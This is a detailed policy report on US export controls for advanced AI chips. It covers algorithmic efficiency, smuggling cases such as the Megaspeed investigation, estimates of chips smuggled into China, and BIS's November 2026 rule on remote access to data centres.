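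*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate drew on more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. At the central rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need only as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 after about three years and three months. This would take about two years at the fast end of the interval and almost six at the slow end. The estimates are based on how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how well they do the tasks that worry governments.

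Developers may not all benefit equally from gains in algorithmic efficiency. Earlier work estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could attribute less than 100-fold to improvements that helped at any scale. They attributed most of the rest to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the transformer, the design behind current language models. A developer with little compute would gain less from these methods, so a limit on chips may slow its progress more than the average rate implies.

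Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can save even more compute because the other model's developer has already done the training that made it capable. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it compared two ways of improving an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition after extensive reinforcement learning. Another, trained on examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, solved 72.6%.

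Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead. But a developer can obtain the stronger model's outputs over the internet, or download an open model and produce them itself. Neither method involves shipping chips across a border, and the record of the new model's training run does not include the compute used to train the stronger model.

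### What a moving limit can still do

Supporters of the controls acknowledge many of these failures and conclude that BIS should update the limits sooner. IFP argued that Chinese firms would probably have built powerful models much faster with full access to American chips. It quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His remark is useful evidence because it comes from someone the controls were meant to restrict, but it does not show how much they delayed his company.

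Matching the theoretical speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, plus the extra power and networking to run them. At about $12,000 each, the price implied by the 2025 order, the chips would cost roughly $170 million. This could exclude a small company. But the 1.3 million H20s on order would have been enough for about 95 such clusters, so a performance limit does little to restrict a rich buyer that can buy as many permitted chips as it likes.

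Delays in setting a new limit also matter, because buyers keep the chips they bought before it. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for almost seven months before BIS restricted it, and about a million H20s had reached China by the time of the 2025 order.

Having more chips remains an advantage as algorithms improve, because an American company can apply the same methods to a larger cluster. A performance limit may therefore help preserve a lead, but it is much less suited to keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach. If the compute needed for that capability halves every eight months, the compute available to a developer would have to fall just as fast. The main threshold for chips is still 4,800, and the stock of chips in China has grown since that threshold was set in 2022.

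## Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

A performance limit determines which chips an exporter may send to China without a licence, but it cannot stop a buyer in another country from forwarding faster chips there. This is diversion, which means moving a lawfully exported item to a place, user or use that the rules do not allow. American prosecutors have brought several diversion cases since 2025.

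The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding. The US government started examining it in 2024 and confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026. No charges against it were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

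### How chips leave the lawful supply chain

Nvidia often has no direct dealings with the final users of its data-centre chips because it sells most of them through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. In a typical smuggling case, an intermediary outside China orders servers from one of these suppliers. The sale would usually be lawful if the intermediary meant to keep the servers.

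An intermediary can deceive a supplier about who will use its servers. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* describes fraud charges that Singapore brought against three men in February 2025. Prosecutors accuse one of them of falsely naming a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025) adds that he controlled the company and that his case involves about $140 million. Prosecutors say the other two, who ran the Singapore cloud company Aperia, falsely promised the American server makers Dell and Supermicro that the servers would not go to unauthorised parties. That alleged fraud was worth about $250 million.

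A false statement can also disguise an export as a domestic sale. According to a plea agreement reported by The Wire China, a buyer arranged to purchase more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo said it had made a standard sale within the United States to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork.

The servers then cross one or more borders. Those in the Singapore case went to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that he did not know whether they had stayed there, adding, "We have no visibility beyond our borders." Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips only since July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026), and companies can still import them without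 one. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies trade and company records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth only about $13.4 million, but C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips.

Tom's Hardware describes American smuggling cases in which companies relabelled hardware or removed the chips from servers after an inspection. A chip can work in a different server, so finding the original server does not establish where its chips are.

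Brokers in China sell the chips to their final users. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that such sales are not illegal there and that resale prices can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charged.

### The server cases

The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement in mid-November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that the alleged smuggling amounted to billions of dollars (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

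Most of that value comes from one case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others over about $2.5 billion of servers that allegedly passed through a front company in Southeast Asia. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and will go on trial in March 2027, and that a co-defendant pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it was a victim of the scheme.

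The $2.5 billion is the value of the front company's purchases. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China.

Other cases are smaller. Fortune (2026) reports that American officials stopped attempts to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 separate H200s. More recently, police arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of chips, according to *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (Tom's Hardware).

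Prosecutors elsewhere often have to rely on other offences. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Seventy-four of the servers reached China before customs officers intercepted the rest. The defendants are charged with forgery and breach of trust for allegedly using forged records of data-centre inspections to get the servers cleared. Taiwan's government is still seeking to make unauthorised exports of such chips to China a crime, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, so its prosecutors have to prove that somebody lied to a supplier or to officials, not just that a chip ended up in China.

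The Commerce Department also says that penalties in export control cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. This increase does not measure the share of smuggling that officials detect.

### Megaspeed's origin and purchases

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, 7Road. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) found that 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, 7Road sold the offshoot to a company controlled by Alice Huang, a Chinese executive, and the offshoot took the name Megaspeed. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation,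 says that Huang's company sold Megaspeed in November 2023 to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

The change of ownership was legally important because Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary, according to The New York Times. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that a company based outside China owned and operated it. Reporters who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. A manager at Megaspeed told them that most of its directors lived in China. The reporters' findings give reason to doubt who controlled Megaspeed, but they do not prove that 7Road or anyone else in China did.

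Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases differ, mainly because they cover different periods and places.

| Source | Nvidia hardware bought | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nearly $2 billion | Imports by its Malaysian subsidiary, June 2024 to June 2025 |
| Bloomberg, summarised by Thairath Online | At least $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips | Imports to Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 |
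| CNN, carried by Scripps News | More than $4 billion | Trade records since March 2023 |
| Earlier press reports, cited by Evertiq | More than $4.8 billion | The two years to November 2026 |

The Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, got most of the shipments that The New York Times counted through Aivres, a California company, rather than directly from Nvidia. Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. American companies need a licence to sell to Inspur, but lawyers told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was an American company. One shipment in June 2024 contained $25.4 million of servers with H800s, which had needed a licence for export to China since October 2023.

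Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and customers may have supplied much of the money it spent. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said that Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The same person said such prepayments were common in the industry, and American rules at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

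### The investigation, 2024 to 2026

Official statements confirm much of the chronology. The most serious claims about what happened to the chips come from unnamed officials and trade records.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry after its monitoring identifies suspicious activity | Joint US statement |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and finds Nvidia equipment still in boxes | Unnamed sources in The New York Times |
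| February 2025 | Singapore starts investigating Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations | Singapore's government, in The Straits Times |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint US statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents check the company on 24 June and interview Alice Huang | US and Singaporean statements |
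| June 2025 to about February 2026 | Speedmatrix continues to receive large shipments of Nvidia chips | New York Times report, described by Tom's Hardware |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence that Huang committed offences over the declarations, but continue to investigate Megaspeed and six other people | Singapore's government |
| November 2026 | Malaysia announces an investigation of Speedmatrix, the United States confirms its criminal investigation, and BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | Official statements |

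The reported shipments after June 2025 are hard to reconcile with earlier accounts. In October 2025 The New York Times wrote that Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced Nvidia chips by late July, and Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. The newspaper later reported that these shipments included H200 and newer Blackwell chips, and that they went to Speedmatrix either directly from Nvidia or through other companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed. If that is right, some of the shipments may have been authorised even though Megaspeed was on the no-sell list.

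Megaspeed denies breaking any law. It says it has cooperated with US inspections and has hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own visits had found no evidence of diversion. Beijing has called the separate allegation that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy "groundless". Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage, and neither the Singaporean nor the US government has confirmed that she targeted Nvidia for a foreign intelligence service.

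Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over that allegation on 12 November 2026, after reports that he and Alice Huang, who is not related to him, had had an affair. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. Democrats in the House of Representatives are investigating whether the company influenced how Commerce handled the case. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

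BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. It cited a significant risk of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Sales to the listed companies now need a licence that BIS will normally refuse, but the listing does not recover chips they already have. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centres not to host or serve the listed companies, so a customer with a lawful rental contract could lose access to chips that had never been moved.

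### Why inspections did not settle the matter

The unopened boxes in Malaysia worried officials because a company can show its equipment to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. The officials suspected that some of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. An inspector would also expect to find unopened boxes at a data centre that was still being fitted out.

Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips during its visits. Trade records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, about 50,000 more than Nvidia catalogued. Nvidia said that all the chips were accounted for, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence that any had gone to China illegally. The gap is hard to interpret because some of the 50,000 could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did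 not visit.

To resolve the difference, an inspector would have to use serial numbers to match every chip delivered by any supplier with a chip on site. The inventory that Megaspeed has commissioned could do this if the lawyers get complete sales records from Nvidia, Aivres and any other supplier. But serial numbers can be faked. In written testimony to Congress, Allen cited reporting that smugglers had used duplicated serial numbers to deceive inspectors. A large order can also pass an inspection and still be part of a smuggling scheme. Epoch AI's count of diverted chips includes 2,400 that a broker obtained for a Chinese appliance maker, although the $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff.

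A perfect match would establish where the chips were on the day of the inventory, but an inspector would still need Megaspeed's customer records to know who had used them. Megaspeed rents out computing power, and the manager who spoke to The New York Times said that most of its clients were Chinese. A Chinese developer could train the same model on rented chips in Malaysia as on smuggled chips at home.

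BIS also had few opportunities to check on Megaspeed. Press reports and official statements describe two American checks, in September 2024 and June 2025, while Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments in the year to June 2025. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records eight months after the first check. Commerce staff have to divide their time between such checks and criminal investigations, a conflict the department was already raising with GAO as a complaint in the 1990s.

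Export controls also depend on other governments, which need American help in return. Singapore says it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed at the check on 24 June 2025, but sources told The New York Times that American officials had passed on their concerns after the visit in September 2024. Singapore says it has repeatedly asked Washington for help getting information from Supermicro since July 2025, and has received little. Supermicro says it has engaged with every request and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

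### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips into China that year, but thought larger operations might follow (CNAS, 2023). By December 2024 its researchers could find 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS, 2025).

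Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. H100 equivalents measure computing speed at 8 bits, so one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as about two and a half H100s. The central estimate for physical chips is 466,000. The range is a cumulative total, although CNN reported it as the number of chips smuggled in a single year. For 2025 alone, Epoch's central estimate is 480,000 H100 equivalents.

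Epoch made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. Epoch assumed that reporters and officials had detected about 25% of diverted chips, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If the known cases involved 150,000 H100 equivalents reaching China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10% and about 190,000 at 80%. The starting figure is also uncertain, because Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the alleged total and no court has ruled on either case.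 Epoch allowed for the possibility that none, some or all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China.

For its other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each typically selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for chips that companies obtained without using these sellers. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both rely on press reports and on guesses about what reporters missed.

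Customs data offer some independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, although countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons, such as differences in how they count goods in transit.

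This uncertainty makes it harder to infer the size of China's training runs from its lawful supply of chips. Epoch's lower figure would be enough for about nine clusters of 32,500 H100s, each able to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, and its upper figure for about 49. But one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, so the total alone doesn't show whether any developer has gathered enough smuggled chips in one place for a run of that size.

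## Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese developer does not need smuggled chips if it can rent the same chips in another country. It can send its data and software over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. Until November 2026, American rules appeared to allow this.

### Why the shipping rules did not clearly cover rental

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the movement of goods, software and technology. A cloud provider that rents out chips keeps them, and the customer receives only the results of its own computation. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

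In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not expressly say whether a chip in a foreign data centre was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. Demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but Chinese companies had less reason to risk smuggling while renting seemed lawful.

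In November 2026 BIS announced that the 2023 control had always covered some rentals. The control targets companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now reads it to apply if such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. BIS told companies that had broken the control under this reading to report themselves.

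Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to give BIS explicit power over rentals. He argued that China could "access our tech through the cloud", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, so WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in its new rule.

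### What a cloud provider can observe

A chip seller sees an order, a buyer and a delivery address, and its involvement may end with the sale. A cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the customer uses the chips, so it knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how many hours. It can also cut off the customer's access, as Heim and Egan pointed out in 2023.

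A company that rents out chips can use its records of chips and hours to calculate the maximum size of a customer's training run. A chip seller does not know how long the buyer will run the chips or how many customers will share them, so it cannot calculate this maximum from its own records.

Power use and network traffic can also indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. When a developer trains a large model, hundreds or thousands of chips typically run under heavy load for weeks and constantly exchange data. When a company serves a finished model to the public, the load tends to rise and fall with demand. These patterns are only clues, and they are harder to interpret when a developer uses inference to produce training data. A provider that rents out whole machines usually cannot read the customer's code or data.

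The provider knows which company signed the contract, but may not know who owns that company or whether it is training a model for somebody else.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to manage the worldwide spread of advanced chips with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule had three main parts:

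- A worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions that sorted countries into tiers. Close allies faced few limits, arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out, and most other countries fell in between.
- An authorisation for approved data-centre operators, which let them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.
- A control on model weights, covering unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

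The control on weights could have applied to rented computing, because it covered some weights that developers produced abroad with controlled chips. A Chinese company that trained a large enough model in Malaysia might have needed a licence to send the weights home. Unlike the limits on chips, this control depended on the number of operations used in training, which only the developer and its cloud provider could have counted.

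Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in May 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the announcement was itself a "rule" that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect.

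Exporters also had to work out which older duties still applied. BIS's May 2026 guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies settled this question for companies that received chips, but companies that only rented chips had to wait until November for an answer.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS filed "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published three days later. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

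The rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and left exporters with several overlapping controls:

| Control | When a licence is needed | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | A covered company buys the chips or uses more than half of the data centre's capacity | None for rentals below the new threshold |
| New data-centre control | A data centre outside the United States gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Commercial recommender systems |
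| New country control | Chips go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Recipients headquartered in the United States |
| Control on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Most shipments of advanced chips | Approved recipients and users |

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of the advanced chips in a group. For the data-centre control, BIS counts only the computing capacity that covered companies can use, not the whole site's. Three Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, even if none did so alone.

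The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight describe as separate sites connected to operate as one pooled resource. The connection can be purely digital, so an operator cannot avoid a licence by splitting a cluster between two buildings and running it as one system.

The control can apply to chips that a data centre already has. If an operator starts using them to serve covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved. The operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase. Exporters must warn buyers of this when they sell chips without a licence.

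Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so the data-centre control does not apply to them. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* call this a loophole. American investigators would find it easier, though, to demand records from a domestic data centre than from a foreign one.

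### What 12 million TPP could train

National Law Review converted the threshold into numbers of current chips:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

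The AI Diffusion Rule allowed each customer to buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half that, though it applies to the capacity covered companies use rather than what one customer buys.

A cluster at the threshold is small compared with those of leading developers, but it can still train a substantial model. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is about 153 days on 758 chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent slightly fewer than 758 H100s and repeat the run in about five months without needing a licence under the new data-centre control. This assumes that each H100 works as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did, which is reasonable because the two chips have the same TPP and the H100 has a faster link. The company would also have to rent no more than half of the data centre's capacity to stay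 outside the 2023 control as BIS now reads it.

The threshold limits how much computing capacity covered companies can use at once, but not for how long, so a developer can do a larger run by taking more time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 758 H100s would still take more than ten years at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, which makes the threshold a serious obstacle to the largest runs. It is only a weak obstacle to a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

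Newer methods would shorten the five months. The central estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is that the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months. If that pace had continued, a developer in November 2026 could match a model from December 2024 with about a seventh of the compute, and the same cluster would need about three weeks. The ends of their confidence interval give a range from about six days to seven weeks. These figures are rough, and a small cluster may gain less than the average.

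A company that wanted a current reasoning model would need to do a lot of reinforcement learning on top of the five months, unless it distilled the reasoning ability from another model.

A customer could also stay under the threshold at each site by renting from several operators. If it rented 700 H100s at each of three unconnected data centres, it would have 2,100, slightly more than DeepSeek used. The sites might count as linked data centres if the customer networked them to train one model, but each operator would see only its own part of the work. An official would find it harder to argue that the sites were linked if the customer used them separately, for instance to produce training data at two and update the model at the third. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be key issues in the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January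 2027.

Officials would struggle to find such clusters from outside. Going by the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, 758 H100s draw about 1 megawatt before cooling and other equipment. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At the new threshold, officials have to rely much more on what operators know about their customers.

### Checking the customer's customers

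A seller needs a licence under the data-centre control only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. On its own, that test would let a seller avoid the licence if the data centre did not disclose its customers and nothing else looked suspicious.

BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and to be able to hand it over. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS now presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

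Checking a company's ultimate parent catches arrangements that checking its address would miss. Apex, for example, is based in Singapore but belongs to Alibaba. BIS added the question of control to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The seller must also look beyond the data centre's owner. This matters for companies like Megaspeed, which had a Singaporean owner on paper but mostly Chinese clients.

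The duty also covers work done on someone else's behalf. According to Holland & Knight, a seller may need a licence if it has reason to know that a customer from an unrestricted country is using the data centre to train models for a Chinese company or to supply that company with models. The data centre's operator would have to know something about the customer's business to detect this, because the customer's ownership would not reveal it.

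These checks would give officials better information about who uses chips and how many, but the information would come from companies that want to make a sale. A data centre that supplies convincing false records may cause the seller no trouble, unlike one that refuses to answer. The seller can't directly see who the data centre's customers are, and the data centre may itself have been deceived about who owns them. A data centre that reports a doubtful customer also risks losing that customer's rent, much as exporters in the 1990s risked losing a customer if they reported misuse of a computer.

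The January 2026 policy on licensed sales to China also relies on customer screening. In both cases, BIS asks private companies to collect evidence abroad that it cannot easily collect itself.

### The five countries and the UAE

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought they had "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence regardless of how many chips the buyer wants or whom it will serve. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will decide licence applications case by case, considering each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement. The Commerce Department can add more countries.

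Shipments to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Each report must list the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date, the destination, and the parties and their parents. The reports do not show whether the chips later moved or what anyone trained on them.

The exemption lets an American cloud company receive chips in Malaysia without the new country licence, but under the data-centre control the company still needs a licence if it provides too much computing capacity to Chinese customers there.

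The UAE gets more favourable treatment. BIS amended its rules for the country in July 2026, and the November rule preserves those changes, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Most shipments need a licence, but BIS reviews applications under a presumption of approval. A shipment is exempt if BIS has already approved the recipient and every end user to receive such chips without a licence. The data-centre control still applies, so an approved Emirati company cannot freely rent large clusters to Chinese developers.

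### The 90 days for existing services

The new measures have been in force since 19 November, although The Straits Times reported that they would take effect 90 days after publication. The 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing "significant" computing capacity to covered companies. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face "future export restrictions". Exporters have a separate 30 days to complete shipments that were already on the way.

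BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Legal 500 also finds it unclear what happens to a data centre that applies for a licence but does not get one in time.

The threat of restrictions on future exports is strongest for an operator that plans to expand, because it will need more American chips. An operator content with its existing hardware has less to lose. BIS could still accuse it of changing how it used its chips without a licence, but there may have been no change if it has served the same Chinese customers since before the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift.

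### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre can provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies without a licence if the companies use it only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter submits an online report to BIS. Recommender systems rank or suggest things to users, such as products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose and, according to A&O Shearman, must not generate text, images, audio, video or software.

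The exemption depends on what the chips compute. This is much harder to establish than the number of chips or which companies use them, which the data-centre control's other tests cover. A customer could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model on the same machines at night. The exemption would then no longer apply, even though the owner, the location and the aggregate TPP had stayed the same.

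The exporter that files the report would have trouble noticing. It may have a contract and a statement from the customer, but it can't monitor the work and it wants to sell the chips. The data-centre operator can monitor power use and network traffic, but these may not show what the customer is training. Companies also train recommender systems on large clusters, and some of those systems use the same transformer design as language models. The operator could inspect the customer's software if its contract allowed it, but the customer might object to revealing its code and its users' data.

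BIS could compare the report with intelligence or visit the data centre. A visit would have the same limitation as the computer checks of the 1990s, when officials could see a machine but not what it had been calculating. The customer could run the declared recommender system during the inspection and another program afterwards. Host-country officials would have the same difficulty. To find out what else had run, an inspector would need ongoing access to the customer's software or reliable logs.

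The summaries by Legal 500 and A&O Shearman describe a submission to BIS but no inspection of the work, and Legal 500 lists the details of the exemption among the questions BIS has left open. Prosecutors could compare the submission with evidence of a hidden training run, but they would first need that evidence from another source, such as a former employee or a leaked document.

### The case for the rule and the objections

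BIS argues that a restriction on buying chips makes little sense if the same companies can rent them. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, according to the text quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS's argument is sound as it applies to access to compute, since a model's capabilities do not depend on whether its developer owned or rented the chips.

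The argument for applying the 2023 control to past rentals is weaker. BIS had advised companies that computing services fell outside the regulations, and it had backed a bill to change that. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". A company that reports itself may be admitting to breaking a rule it did not know existed, but it risks prosecution if it stays silent and BIS's interpretation is upheld.

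The rule affects data-centre companies in South-East Asia most immediately. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that he expected "delays of months" for new projects involving companies with Chinese links (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*). Lenders may hold back money until a developer can say when its chips will arrive. Hendrichs also expected problems for telecoms companies, research institutes and others that want to own their chips. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider would be less affected, so the rule may push customers towards American firms.

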